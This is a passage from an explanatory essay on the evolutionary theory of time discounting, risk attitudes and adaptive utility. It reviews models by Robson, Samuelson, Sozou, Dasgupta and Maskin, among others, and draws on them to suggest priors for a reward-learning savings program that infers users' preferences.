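Better evidence comes from living foragers, whose numbers often grow by more than 2% a year. Their ancestors could not have kept growing that fast, so either something regularly reduced their numbers or today's foragers are a poor guide to the past. Food shortages could also have limited growth without any catastrophe. In a model from *Evolution of Fast and Slow Life Histories in Resource-Constrained Populations* (2026), the direction of selection reverses once a population reaches the limit of its resources. If human ancestors spent most of their history near such a limit, and hunger kept births down, the discount rate would have been close to the ordinary death rate of about 2% a year.

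Catastrophes can also make the discount rate vary with age. Robson and Samuelson show that if catastrophes affect different ages somewhat differently, but with equal variability, the rate should fall as people get older. If catastrophes instead affect only newborns, by an amount that depends on the parent's age, the rate can rise. Neither pattern makes people change their plans, because a woman who discounts the year between 40 and 41 at 3% does so whether she is now 20 or 39. A rate tied to age, as in Rogers's model, therefore cannot explain the unused gym membership from the first section.

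### An unknown hazard

A separate line of work starts from the risk that a reward will disappear before anyone can collect it. Suppose a promised payment has a constant chance h per unit of time, called its hazard, of falling through. The probability that the payment is still available after time t is exp(−ht), so someone who cares only about the expected payment will discount exponentially at rate h.

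In 1998 Peter Sozou asked what happens if the person does not know h. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, set out the answer. Let her beliefs about h follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low hazards are the most likely and very high ones are rare. To find the discount factor, average exp(−ht) over these beliefs:

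∫ (1/k) exp(−h/k) × exp(−ht) dh = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

The integral from zero to infinity gives the hyperbolic curve that many experiments find. If she knows the hazard is 10% a year, a payment 30 years away keeps 5% of its value. If 10% is only the mean of her beliefs, it keeps 25%, because most of its value comes from the possibility that the hazard is low. Other beliefs lead to other curves. As *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) points out, the exponential discounting that is standard in reinforcement learning corresponds to being certain of the hazard.

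If the payment is still on offer after a long wait, the hazard is probably low. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives the rule for updating beliefs about the hazard. In Sozou's case, the expected hazard falls from k to k/(1 + kt) after a wait of t.

On this account, the woman who takes 50 dollars now over 60 in a month need not dislike waiting. If her beliefs about the monthly hazard of such promises failing have a mean of 25%, the 60 dollars are worth 60/1.25 = 48 to her, so she takes the 50. If she has to choose between 50 dollars in twelve months and 60 in thirteen, the first is worth 50/4 = 12.5 and the second 60/4.25 = 14.1, so she prefers the 60. A year later, if the offer still stands, her expected hazard has dropped to 6.25% a month. The 60 dollars, now a month away, are worth 56.5 to her, so she still prefers them to the 50.

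Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, object that Sozou's model does not explain why people change their minds. Asked in February, many people would rather do a seven-hour tax return on April 1 than an eight-hour one on April 15, but at the end of March they want to postpone it. On Sozou's account, they should become more determined to do it on April 1, because the chore has not gone away. Hyperbolic discounting can mean that people are more patient about distant choices than about near ones, which Sozou's model explains, or that they become less patient about the same choice as it approaches, which the model rules out.

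The savings program can use this difference by repeating the question after a year. At first, a woman who doubts that anyone will pay her and a woman who feels an extra pull towards immediate cash both choose the 60 dollars in thirteen months. When asked again, the doubtful woman keeps to her choice, while the other often takes the 50 dollars.

### An uncertain date

Dasgupta and Maskin explain such reversals by uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. In their example, a blackbird can wait for berries to ripen at either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but crows may come and eat all the berries while it waits. The blackberries contain more calories but will probably ripen later, and either kind may ripen early.

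In a numerical example, the raspberries are worth 100 and ripen by day 5, and the blackberries are worth 125 and ripen by day 10. Each bush has a chance of 8 percentage points per day of ripening early, so the raspberries have a 40% chance of ripening before day 5 and the blackberries an 80% chance of ripening before day 10. The crows pose a hazard of 10% a day. At the start, the expected value is 68 for the raspberries and 72 for the blackberries, so the bird watches the blackberries. If neither has ripened by day 3, the expected value is 84 for the raspberries and 83 for the blackberries, so the bird does better to move to the raspberries.

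Each day without ripe berries reduces the chance of an early meal, and the bird loses more from this at the blackberry bush, where the meal is larger. The bird is right to switch, and it would gain nothing from committing to its first choice. Dasgupta and Maskin prove the result for a wide class of uncertain dates, but not for all. If the raspberries alone could ripen early, waiting would not make them relatively more attractive.

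The switch becomes a mistake when the dates are fixed. Dasgupta and Maskin assume that an animal can see how large a reward is and roughly when it is due, but not how likely it is to come early. Selection then produces an urge that suits the average case. Christmas has a fixed date, but people who save for it still feel the urge to spend the money in August, and some put it in accounts they can't withdraw from until December.

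Experiments with pigeons fit this account. The birds chose between a small amount of food soon and a larger amount later, and could change their choice after a while. Pecking a third key at the start removed the chance to switch. Few birds used that key in the early rounds. Most of the birds that eventually used it regularly had often chosen the larger reward and then switched to the smaller one. They seem to have learned that the urge to switch misled them in this setting.

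Unlike Sozou's, this model helps somewhat to separate wants from errors, because it predicts when the pull towards an early reward will be useful and when it won't. But it doesn't show that any particular person's impatience comes from this source. The pigeons would behave the same way if their urge had some other origin.

### Impatience that depends on information

Hazard models explain much apparent impatience as doubt that a delayed reward will arrive. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* separates Sozou's account into two assumptions. A person's estimated probability of getting a reward falls hyperbolically with delay, and she values the reward at its size multiplied by this probability. Under these assumptions, a dislike of waiting has no effect on how she values the reward. Story and colleagues report that Takahashi and colleagues tested the account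 and found that people's estimates do fall hyperbolically, and that people whose estimates fell faster also discounted more steeply.

Epper and Fehr-Duda show in *Risk in Time* that even a constant, known risk can produce such a curve, with discount rates that are higher than a person's pure time preference and fall with delay. This happens if cutting the chance of payment by a tenth bothers people more when payment was nearly certain than when it was already doubtful.

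Robson and Samuelson object to building these risks into preferences because they want to keep what people prefer separate from what is available to them. They also point out that Sozou, like Dasgupta and Maskin, assumes that evolution maximizes total consumption without deriving this from population growth. Population growth alone would produce discounting even if every reward were certain. Separating preferences from risks matters for reward learning because a user who doubts a promise should change her choice when a bank guarantees the payment, whereas a user who cares less about next month should not. If the learner represents both doubt and impatience as one discount rate in the reward function, it will still treat the first user as impatient after her doubts are gone.

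Robson and Robalino also expect selection to have made the demographic part of discounting adjustable. They consider an environment that switches between two states, each favouring a different pattern of births. If the switches are rare and people can tell which state they are in, a type that adjusts grows faster than any type with fixed behaviour. Their biological example is the North American red squirrel, whose first births came 18 days earlier when spruce cones became more abundant.

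The Euler-Lotka equation implies that higher death rates increase discounting only under certain conditions. If mortality rises by the same amount for everyone and fertility stays the same, population growth falls by just as much and the discount rate does not change. If one person's risk rises while the rest of the population grows as before, λ/S goes up for her and she should discount more. Robson and Samuelson cite a finding by Wilson and Daly that women in Chicago neighbourhoods with high mortality tend to have children earlier. The theory predicts this for differences within a population, although such neighbourhoods also differ in income and much else.

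Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. An international survey of 80,000 people found Swedes unusually patient and Egyptians impatient. Since long-run population growth was near zero everywhere, Robson and Robalino predict more impatience where ancestors had both high mortality and high fertility. They ask whether Egypt had these conditions and Sweden did not, but offer no data.

What a person loses by waiting can also change from day to day. Story and colleagues describe a lawyer, paid by the hour, who buys a sandwich on a weekday to get back to work but queues for a better lunch on a Saturday. A learner given data only on her weekday lunches would overestimate how much she minds waiting.

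### Field and laboratory estimates

The catastrophe model's rate of 5.5% is close to the rates economists use for whole economies, which *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) reports are typically around 5% a year. Robson and Robalino say that about 5% also covers most non-experimental estimates of pure time preference. This agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because Robson and Samuelson set out to explain discount rates higher than the mortality rate, and nobody has measured the catastrophes they use to explain the difference.

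Experiments give much higher figures. *The Paradox of Doom* cites an average of about 33% a year across studies of adults, with wide uncertainty. People were less patient about health than about money, and they seem to be more patient in natural surroundings than in cities. Unless something else explains her choice, the woman with the 50 dollars discounts far more steeply, by at least a sixth a month. Compounding 60/50 over twelve months gives an interest rate of almost 800% a year.

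Robson and Robalino doubt that discount rates measured in the laboratory apply outside it, and suggest that some of the apparent impatience arises because people find it hard to work out what delayed sums are worth. Hazards can explain another part, since participants may trust the researchers less than a bank, and under Sozou's curve the annual rate is highest for the short delays that many experiments use. The choice of participants may also matter. Rogers noted that studies of college students found rapid discounting and studies of people close to retirement did not. An economy's rate also need not be the average of its members' rates, as *The Paradox of Doom* observes.

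These explanations are compatible, and the sources do not break down how much each contributes. Treating 5% as the true rate and everything above it as error would therefore be a mistake.

### A prior for discounting

A savings program could model the discount curve with one part for pure time preference and another for the chance that the payment falls through. Evolutionary theory supports an exponential form for the first and a form like 1/(1 + kt) for the second, where k depends on who promises the payment and falls as they keep their promises. Dasgupta and Maskin give a reason to add a third part, an extra pull towards rewards that are nearly within reach, but they don't estimate its size.

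The demographic models put the centre of the first part between about 2 and 7% a year. The lower end applies if scarcity limited ancestral births, and the upper end if catastrophes limited the population. At 5.5% a year, a month's wait reduces the value of 60 dollars by only 27 cents. A program with this prior would therefore consider the woman's rent, her trust in the payer or a lapse before concluding that she gives up 10 of the 60 dollars merely to avoid a month's wait. Since the evidence for the catastrophes is so thin, the prior should give some probability to higher rates.

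Evolutionary theory is a poor guide to how discounting changes with age. Robson and Samuelson expect high discount rates in childhood and again in old age, when mortality is high, although transfers to children and grandchildren may keep old people's rates down. Rogers expected a peak in early adulthood. Story and colleagues cite several studies in which discounting falls over the lifespan, and a program learning human rewards would do better to use such measurements directly.

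The dependence on circumstances is more useful because the program can use it to determine what to carry over from one decision to another. If a user rejects delayed payments from an unreliable employer, a program with a single discount rate will predict that she will neglect her pension as well. A program with a separate hazard for each payer can infer that she distrusts her employer and still predict that she will save.

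## Attitudes to risk

A catastrophe that kills half a population holds back its growth more than the same number of deaths spread over many years. The same arithmetic applies to births, so natural selection can favor different attitudes to two kinds of risk. Economists call a risk idiosyncratic when each person's outcome comes from a separate draw, as when every hunter has his own luck with game, and aggregate when a single draw determines everyone's outcome, as when the rains fail across a region.

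### Separate gambles and expected utility

Robson and Robalino begin with a large population in which each person's number of offspring depends on chance, independently of everyone else's. Good and bad luck cancel out across so many people, so the average number of offspring per person is very close to the expected number. The population multiplies by that number in each generation. Selection therefore favours people who choose the gamble with the highest expected number of offspring, however widely the outcomes vary.

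People usually gamble with food or money, though, and not directly with children. Let f(r) be the expected number of offspring of a person with resources r. As long as the outcomes are separate, selection favours the gamble with the highest value of

E[f(r)]

This is expected utility, the standard economic theory of choice under risk, with f as the utility function. Any caution about resources comes from the curvature of f. Suppose f(r) = √r, so each extra unit of food adds fewer offspring than the one before. A forager can gather a sure amount of food or hunt, with an even chance of 1 or 9 units. Hunting brings 5 units on average. But 1 unit supports one child and 9 units support three, so she can expect 2 offspring from hunting, the same as from a sure 4 units. She should gather only if that yields more than 4 units.

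The curve can change with circumstances. Suppose that in a harsh season a forager with less than 6 units has 0.5 offspring on average, while one with 9 units has 2.5. Gathering a sure 5 units then gives her 0.5 offspring, and hunting gives her 1.5. In a mild season gathering is better, with 2.24 offspring against 2 for hunting. As with discounting, selection favours people who adjust to their circumstances when they can recognize them, which biologists call plasticity. If a user gambles when she is short of the rent, a reward learner should therefore not infer that she will gamble with her pension.

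This argument explains caution about large stakes better than caution about small ones. A smooth curve is almost straight over a short stretch, so someone whose f depends on the total food she eats in a year should be nearly risk-neutral about a gamble over one lunch. Yet people are often cautious in laboratory gambles over a few dollars. This caution needs another explanation, such as utility that adapts to the outcomes at hand or the difficulty of working out what a gamble is worth. S-shaped utility functions, the extra weight people give to small probabilities, and gambling for status also need separate explanations.

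### Shared gambles and the logarithm

Suppose each person has either one or three offspring, with even odds. If everyone tosses a separate coin, the population doubles every generation. If a single toss decides for everyone, the population stays the same size in about half of the generations and triples in the others, so it typically triples every two generations, or grows by a factor of about 1.73 per generation. A type that always has 1.8 offspring would therefore grow more slowly than a type that tosses separate coins, but faster than a type that shares one toss. Starting from 1,000 people, ten generations produce about 1,024,000 people with separate tosses, 357,000 with 1.8 offspring each and, typically, 243,000 with a shared toss.

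The expected number of shared gamblers is also 1,024,000, but most of that average comes from rare runs of good luck. They have a 38% chance of outnumbering the 1.8 type after ten generations, 24% after a hundred and about 1% after a thousand.

Gambles can mix the two kinds of risk. If the environment is in state s with probability p(s), the long-run growth rate is

sum over all states of p(s) × ln(expected offspring in state s)

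Within any one state of the environment, individuals' independent risks average out across the population. Growth factors multiply across generations, so their logarithms add. If all the risk is shared, selection favours the highest expected logarithm of the number of offspring, which gives bad outcomes extra weight. Robson published this result in 1996 in *A Biological Basis for Expected and Non-expected Utility*, which appears in the collection *Biological Economics*.

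If one draw decides the outcome for all the hunters, the forager's gamble is worth √3 offspring, the same as a sure 3 units of food, instead of the 4 units it is worth when their draws are independent. If she can gather 3.5 units, she should hunt when the risk is independent and gather when it is shared. *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) shows that sharing the risk always adds caution in this setting. It raises the usual measure of absolute risk aversion, −f″/f′, by f′/f, which doubles it for the forager.

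The logarithm also explains why catastrophes in the discounting model slow growth so much. A catastrophe that kills half the population one year in twenty gives each person an average annual risk of death of only 2.5%, but it lowers the annual growth rate by 3.5 percentage points.

Robson and Robalino describe a 2001 model by Curry that expresses the result as a preference. People of the successful type maximize the expected ratio of their own number of offspring to the average number that other people have. A child born when other people have one each makes up a larger share of the next generation than a child born when they have three. People with this preference therefore dislike correlation between their own outcomes and other people's. They take account of what others get only because it changes how much their own offspring count.

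### How the treatment of time changes the result

In the coin example, everyone reproduces at the same time, once per generation. Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, instead let births and deaths happen at any time. They found that when the gambles affect birth and death rates, shared and separate gambles lead to the same long-run growth.

In the simplest version, newborns can have children at once, so the population grows like money at continuously compounded interest. Suppose one draw per period sets everyone's growth rate at either 0 or 1.10. The population then multiplies by exp(0) = 1 or exp(1.10) = 3, as in the coin example, and by 1.73 per period in the long run. Separate draws would average out to a growth rate of 0.55, which also multiplies the population by exp(0.55) = 1.73 per period, so sharing the risk does not reduce long-run growth.

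Robson and Samuelson point out that the two calculations do not conflict. The shared gamble is worse than a sure 2 offspring, which is its average number, and exactly as good as steady growth at its average rate. Selection therefore penalizes shared risk if the alternative is a separate gamble for each person that averages out numbers of offspring, but not if it averages out rates of having them.

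Robatto and Szentes distinguish natural disasters from changes in food or water, because a disaster reduces the population all at once instead of changing a rate. In an interview with the Wisconsin School of Business, Robatto says that whether the risk is shared affects people's behaviour towards disasters but not towards these changes. Their result therefore does not contradict the catastrophe model of discounting.

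For ordinary good and bad years, the equivalence holds only if fertility and mortality do not depend on age, as Heller and Robson (2021) note. Robson and Samuelson therefore add a childhood to the model. Women have no births before age M and a constant rate of births, μ, afterwards. If λ now stands for the population's growth rate plus its mortality rate, the Euler-Lotka equation becomes

μ = λ × exp(λM)

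With M = 15 and 0.10 daughters a year, λ is 4.8%. If everyone's fertility instead alternates between 0.05 and 0.15, staying at each level for a long time, λ alternates between 3.1% and 6.1% and averages 4.6%. These shared swings lower average λ as much as a permanent fall in fertility from 0.10 to about 0.091 daughters a year. Swings around the same average that were independent across individuals would not lower it.

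Robson and Samuelson measure this caution with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for someone who cares only about the average and 1 for someone who maximizes the expected logarithm. In this example it is 0.66. It falls to 0 if women can have children from birth, as in Robatto and Szentes's simplest case, and approaches 1, the value in Robson's model, as the wait before they can have children becomes very long.

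The direction of the effect can also depend on age. Robson and Samuelson consider small, lasting changes in fertility at one age. If the whole population shares them, these changes speed up long-run growth when they affect young adults and slow it when they affect older ones. More births make a population younger, so a rise in young mothers' fertility also increases the share of the population that benefits from it, while a rise in older mothers' fertility reduces that share.

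If extra income turns into extra births, young adults should seek shared risks to their income and older adults should avoid them. Robson and Samuelson suggest that this could help explain why people leave the stock market as they age, but the evidence they cite is mixed. One study found that willingness to take risks declines steadily until about 65. Another found that people don't gradually reduce the share of their savings they hold in stocks, although some older people sell all their stocks around the time they start to draw on their savings.

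Robson and Samuelson also find that shared risks to survival can look harmful or beneficial depending on how a model describes them. Suppose that people have one child on average at age 1, and another at age 2 if they are still alive. In good times 90% survive from age 1 to age 2, in bad times 10% do, and each state lasts a long while. The population then multiplies by about 1.31 per period in the long run. If survival were constant at 50%, the average of the two probabilities, the population would multiply by 1.37, so the shared risk looks harmful. But if a modeller instead averages the two instantaneous mortality rates, survival is 30% and the population would multiply by only 1.24, so the same risk looks beneficial.

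Both averages can be correct. If each person's luck lasted for the whole period, half the people would have a 90% chance of surviving and half a 10% chance, so 50% would survive. If each person's luck changed from moment to moment, everyone would spend half the time under each mortality rate, and 30% would survive.

The designer of a savings program could use the evolutionary literature to justify a prior that users avoid shared risks, that they are indifferent to them, or that young users seek them out. The right choice depends on which ages suffered most in ancestral bad years and how long each person's luck lasted, both of which are hard to establish.

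### An experiment with a shared laser

Robson and Robalino accept that theory alone cannot settle the matter and turn to an experiment in Oprea and Robalino's 2024 working paper, *Are Humans More Averse to Aggregate Risk?* Oprea and Robalino first prove what each model implies for ordinary consumption. People should dislike correlation between their own consumption and other people's if selection penalizes shared risks to offspring, be indifferent to it if selection is neutral, and like it if selection favours shared risks.

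*The "bomb" risk elicitation task* (Crosetto and Filippin, 2013) describes a task in which people earn more for every box they collect but lose everything if one of their boxes contains a bomb. In an adapted version, a participant stacks up to 50 boxes and a laser then fires at a random height. If the laser misses the stack, the participant earns a fixed sum per box. If it hits, they earn nothing. The laser misses a stack of 25 boxes about half the time, so a stack of that height earns the value of 12.5 boxes on average, the highest average possible. Participants who played alone stacked 19.5 boxes on average. The laser misses a stack of about that height 61% of the time, and the stack earns the value of 11.9 boxes on average.

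Each participant also played one of three social versions:

- **Imposed:** her choice set the height of her own stack and those of 30 other people, and they all faced the same laser, so everyone won or lost together.
- **Positive correlation:** she chose only her own stack, but saw the stacks of 30 others who faced the same laser.
- **Negative correlation:** she again saw 30 other stacks, but her own hung from the ceiling, so a low shot that hit the others would usually miss hers.

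For any given number of boxes, her own chances were the same as when she played alone. Someone who cares only about her own payoff should therefore choose the same number every time.

Robson and Robalino describe the results with a utility function x^r, where r is 1 for a risk-neutral person and lower for a more cautious one. They report that r was 0.738 for people playing alone and fell by 0.0118 when participants also chose for others. The drop was statistically significant and, they say, similar in size to the difference between men and women, but it is very small, corresponding to about a fifth of a box. Participants also took significantly less risk under positive correlation. Under negative correlation they took slightly more risk than when alone, but not significantly so.

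Correlation itself is a likelier cause of participants' extra caution than care with other people's money or copying the stacks they saw. Care with other people's money cannot explain why participants were cautious when they chose only for themselves. Participants also saw other people's stacks under negative correlation, but the extra caution disappeared there, which is evidence against copying.

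The experiment is weaker evidence that this caution has an evolutionary origin. Anyone who values money more when others have less will dislike correlated payoffs, whatever the reason for that preference. The theory also concerns risks that a large population shares. Sharing luck with 30 people barely affects such a population's growth, so Oprea and Robalino have to assume that people carry over a rule of thumb from larger groups to smaller ones.

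Psychologists find that people are more afraid of risks they cannot influence. Robson and Samuelson suggest that people may use control as a rule of thumb for whether a risk is theirs alone or shared with others, since a feeling of control may often have indicated the former. Someone who drives across the country because she is afraid of flying avoids a risk that she cannot control and would share with everyone on board. We cannot tell from her choice alone whether she is bothered by the lack of control or by the fact that the risk is shared.

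### Why people should differ

The logarithmic result also implies that people's attitudes to shared risk should differ. Heller and Nehama (2023) show in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* that a population grows fastest in the long run if some members are more cautious than others.

In the coin example, a type whose members all take the sure 1.8 offspring multiplies by 1.8 per generation, and one whose members all take the shared gamble multiplies by 1.73. If three-eighths of a type's members gamble and the rest take the sure option, the type averages 1.5 offspring per person in bad generations and 2.25 in good ones. In the long run it multiplies by √(1.5 × 2.25) ≈ 1.84 per generation, faster than either uniform type.

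According to Heller and Nehama, the least cautious members of the best population value a shared gamble at its ordinary average, which is 2 in this example. The most cautious value it at its harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low outcomes and is 1.5 here. The population does almost as well if its members' coefficients of relative risk aversion are spread evenly between 0 and 2. In the example, everyone with a coefficient below about 0.74 would then gamble, which is 37% of the population, or almost exactly three-eighths.

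The model favours a gene whose carriers differ in whether they gamble, perhaps through chance or upbringing, so it does not imply that cautious parents have cautious children. A gene that made all its carriers gamble would still multiply by only 1.73, so it would spread more slowly than one whose carriers all took the sure 1.8.

The even spread from 0 to 2 is one of the few evolutionary results that provide a probability distribution, so a reward learner could use it as a prior for a new user's attitude to shared risks. But the coefficients apply to numbers of offspring, and converting them to coefficients for income requires the unknown function f. If offspring increase with the square root of income, for example, they would run only from 0.5 to 1.5.

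### A prior for shared and separate risks

Reward functions usually score a person's own outcomes. The forager who can gather 3.5 units of food has the same chances of getting 1 or 9 units from hunting whether or not others share her luck, so any reward function that depends only on her own food must give hunting the same expected score in both cases. If she hunts in one case and gathers in the other, the learner has to treat one of her choices as an error or the two options as equally good. More observations of her choices will not solve this, because she is responding to whether others share her luck, which the reward function leaves out.

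One solution is to include what other people receive in the description of each outcome. The reward could then depend on the ratio of a person's own outcome to the average, as in Curry's model. Another is to give each user two coefficients of risk aversion, one for separate risks and one for shared risks. The prior would then mainly concern the difference between them. Robson and Samuelson's example with a childhood suggests a difference of 0.66 for offspring, while Oprea and Robalino found a difference of about 0.01 for money in an experiment when participants also chose for others.

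The experiment measured living people, so it should count for more than a model of ancestral births. A sensible prior would put most of its weight on a small positive difference. It should leave some room for negative values among young adults, and for larger values because only 31 people shared the outcome in the experiment.

Investment data would be a poor way to refine this prior. An investor may lose her job in the same recession that lowers the value of her shares, so she has reason to avoid shares that follow the economy even if she cares only about her own money. Standard finance theory also predicts that investors dislike market-wide risks, because diversification cannot remove them. A savings program could provide better data by offering its users the same small prize draw in two forms, with either a separate draw for each user or a single draw for everybody.

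The distinction also matters for what the program recommends. If it moves a million users from different investments into the same fund, they will all gain or lose together. If each user's odds stayed the same, a reward function based on each user's own payoffs would score both arrangements equally, even if every user preferred to keep the risks separate.

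## Utility that adapts to circumstances

Adaptive utility, which rescales to the range of outcomes a person currently faces, could explain why people are cautious about small gambles. A few dollars can matter a great deal when nothing larger is at stake.

The evolutionary argument for adaptive utility is that if people can tell apart only a few levels of value, selection should place these distinctions where choices are most common. Robson and Robalino compare this to setting the range of a voltmeter. The needle barely moves if the range is too high and sticks at the top if it is too low.

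### Where to place a few distinctions

In their basic model, a person chooses between two options. Each option's outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution between 0 and 1, and higher outcomes are better for fitness. F(x) is the probability that an outcome is below x. The person sees only which of her thresholds each outcome exceeds. If both outcomes fall between the same two thresholds, she picks at random and is wrong half the time.

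Suppose she has a single threshold at x. Both outcomes fall below it with probability F(x)² and above it with probability (1 − F(x))², so

P(error) = ½ F(x)² + ½ (1 − F(x))²

Her error rate is lowest when F(x) = ½, so the best threshold is the median, where she errs 25% of the time. If only the best fifth of outcomes exceeded the threshold, she would err 34% of the time, because both outcomes in most pairs would fall below it.

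N thresholds create N + 1 intervals, and the probability of error is half the sum of the intervals' squared probabilities. That sum is smallest when all the intervals are equally likely, so the thresholds belong at equal steps of probability. Both outcomes then land in any given interval with probability 1/(N + 1)², which gives

P(error) = (N + 1) × ½ × 1/(N + 1)² = 1/(2(N + 1))

With nine thresholds, one at each tenth of the distribution, she errs 5% of the time.

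A simple measure of an outcome's utility is the share of thresholds it exceeds. As the number of thresholds grows, this share approaches F(x), the outcome's percentile rank. Utility is therefore steep where outcomes are common and nearly flat where they are rare.

The person can arrive at these thresholds without knowing the distribution. Robson and Robalino describe a rule under which the thresholds on either side of each new outcome move a small step towards it. Each threshold drifts towards whichever neighbouring interval contains more of the outcomes, and settles where the two contain equally many. If the distribution changes, the thresholds start moving again. They claim only that a simple rule can get close to the best thresholds, not that this one is the best possible.

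### One outcome with two utilities

Suppose outcomes are at first spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that F(x) = x and an outcome of 0.8 has a utility of 0.8. Conditions then improve, and F(x) becomes x⁵, which raises the average outcome from 0.5 to about 0.83. Once the person has adapted, an outcome of 0.8 has a utility of 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. That outcome does as much for her fitness as before, but it is now better than only about a third of the outcomes she encounters.

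Her choices change too. Suppose they follow the Boltzmann model with β = 10. Before the improvement, she picks 0.9 over 0.8 73% of the time, and 0.3 over 0.2 equally often. Afterwards, she picks 0.9 over 0.8 93% of the time, but 0.3 over 0.2 barely more than half the time. A learner that attributed this change entirely to her reward function would conclude that she had come to care much more about good outcomes and had stopped caring about bad ones. If its choice model included the range of outcomes she had recently met, it could explain both periods with the same reward function.

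Adaptive utility can also explain caution about small sums, provided that people use it to value gambles. Suppose a person's prizes range from 0 to 10 dollars, with a density that peaks at 5 and falls in a straight line to zero at either end. Her percentile-rank utility is then S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat at the ends. She values an even chance of 5 or 9 dollars at 6.39, below its average of 7, and an even chance of 1 or 5 dollars at 3.61, above its average of 3. She is therefore cautious about good prizes and takes risks with poor ones, and she would do the same if every prize were a thousand times larger. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological theory of choice under risk, uses a similar S-shape around a reference point.

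Equal steps of probability are best only if all errors matter equally. Confusing two nearly identical outcomes does little harm, while other mistakes can be serious. Netzer (2009), in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, finds that utility should rise most steeply where people choose often and where mistakes greatly reduce fitness. The model also offers an explanation for conflicts between short-run and long-run interests.

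A short calculation shows how the frequency of choices and the cost of mistakes combine when there are many thresholds. Let f be the density of outcomes at some point, s the rate at which fitness rises there, and h the density of thresholds. Intervals there have a width of about 1/h. The chance that both outcomes land in the same interval is proportional to f²/h², and the average cost of confusing them to s/h. Since there are h intervals per unit of range, the expected loss per unit is proportional to f²s/h². For a fixed number of thresholds, the total loss is smallest when

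h is proportional to (f² × s)^(1/3)

Making mistakes eight times as harmful therefore only doubles the density of thresholds. If fitness rises at the same rate everywhere, the outcome of 0.8 has a utility of 0.44 after the improvement, compared with 0.33 under the simpler rule, so utility still adapts, but less.

### Happiness as a measuring instrument

*Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) applies similar reasoning to feelings. A forager decides where to look for fruit, and how much she finds depends partly on luck. Her happiness depends on the amount she brings home, and she chooses the place with the highest expected happiness. The body can produce happiness only within fixed bounds, here 0 and 1, and she cannot tell two places apart if their expected happiness is too similar.

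The best happiness function under these constraints is a single step from 0 below a benchmark to 1 above it. As the perceptual error shrinks, the benchmark approaches the amount she can expect from the best place. Suppose the best place yields 10 kilograms on average and another yields 9.9, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 kilogram. With a benchmark of 10, her expected happiness is 0.50 at the best place and 0.46 at the other. If the benchmark were still at 7, left over from a poorer season, she would almost always exceed it at either place, and the difference in expected happiness would shrink from 0.04 to 0.0005.

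The benchmark must therefore change with conditions. In one of Rayo and Becker's examples, conditions drift at random, so yesterday's harvest is the best forecast of today's and becomes the benchmark. The forager is happy if she does better than yesterday. Her expected happiness is the same every day, however much her harvests have grown. The benchmark can also include other people's harvests, because they help separate her own performance from luck that everyone shares.

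All-or-nothing happiness follows from assuming that feelings within the bounds place no burden on the body. If stronger feelings are increasingly burdensome, the best happiness function can be a smooth S-shape around the benchmark.

### Noisy impressions and probability weights

Thresholds are a crude picture of perception. *Risk Perception* (Netzer, Robson and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with continuous, noisy impressions. A person considers the possible outcomes of a gamble many times. Each time, an outcome r produces an impression m(r) plus random noise, where m is an increasing function. In the simplest version, she averages all the impressions and converts the average back into an amount.

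If m(r) = √r, a forager with an even chance of 1 or 9 units of food has impressions that average (1 + 3)/2 = 2, which she converts back into 2² = 4 units. She therefore values the gamble at 4 units, although it yields 5 on average. The forager in the previous section also valued it at 4, but in that case the square root described how food turned into offspring. Here every unit of food could be equally good for fitness, and the forager's caution would then come from a mistake in combining impressions. Netzer and colleagues stress that such risk attitudes do not reflect true preferences.

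If she kept her impressions of the two outcomes separate, she would recover 1 and 9 and correctly value the gamble at 5. This kind of caution should therefore fade as people learn to distinguish the possible outcomes. In a version of the model with prior beliefs, it should also grow under time pressure. Caution that comes from diminishing returns would persist regardless of experience. A reward learner could use this difference to help decide whether the curve belongs in the reward function or the choice model.

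The 2022 lecture slides *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making* distinguish early noise, which affects a person's evidence about the options, from late noise, which affects her response after she has valued them correctly. The Boltzmann model usually represents late noise. Early noise can bias a person's estimates of an option's features, and a learner that assumes only late noise may wrongly infer a preference from this bias.

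Perceptual limits may also explain why people often act as if small probabilities were larger than they are. Netzer and colleagues show that the best m is steep for common rewards and flat for extreme ones, so people perceive extreme rewards poorly. Precision matters only in close choices, where extreme rewards come disproportionately from unlikely states, because an extreme reward in a likely state usually makes a gamble clearly good or clearly bad. A person can compensate for perceiving extreme rewards poorly by thinking about unlikely states more often than they occur.

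This extra attention does no harm if she corrects for it. Suppose a traveller has a 1% chance of losing a bag worth $1,000, but 5% of her thoughts about the trip concern the loss. If she keeps the two possibilities separate, she gives the loss its true probability and values insurance at $10. If she averages all her impressions, and m is roughly linear over this range, she values it at $50. Netzer and colleagues note that insurance advertisers could exploit this kind of error by focusing on the worst cases.

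Population growth may also explain why people distort probabilities. If one coin toss decides whether everyone in a population has one or three offspring, the gamble is worth only 1.73 offspring each. A person who can judge gambles only by a weighted average would reach this value if she gave the bad outcome a weight of 63% instead of 50%. If she corrected the probabilities but still used a weighted average, she would do worse, because she would choose the shared toss over a sure 1.8 offspring.

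This correction adds weight only to bad outcomes and is useful only for shared risks, so it can't explain why people buy lottery tickets. Extra attention to rare states can raise the weight of rare gains as well as rare losses. A prior for probability weights would need to allow for both patterns, but neither model determines how common each is among people today.

### What the monkey experiment shows

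*Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (Stauffer, Lak and Schultz, 2014) linked monkeys' dopamine neurons to utility and found that both monkeys had S-shaped utility functions. They took risks when a gamble gave 0.1 or 0.4 millilitres of juice, and avoided risk when it gave 0.9 or 1.2.

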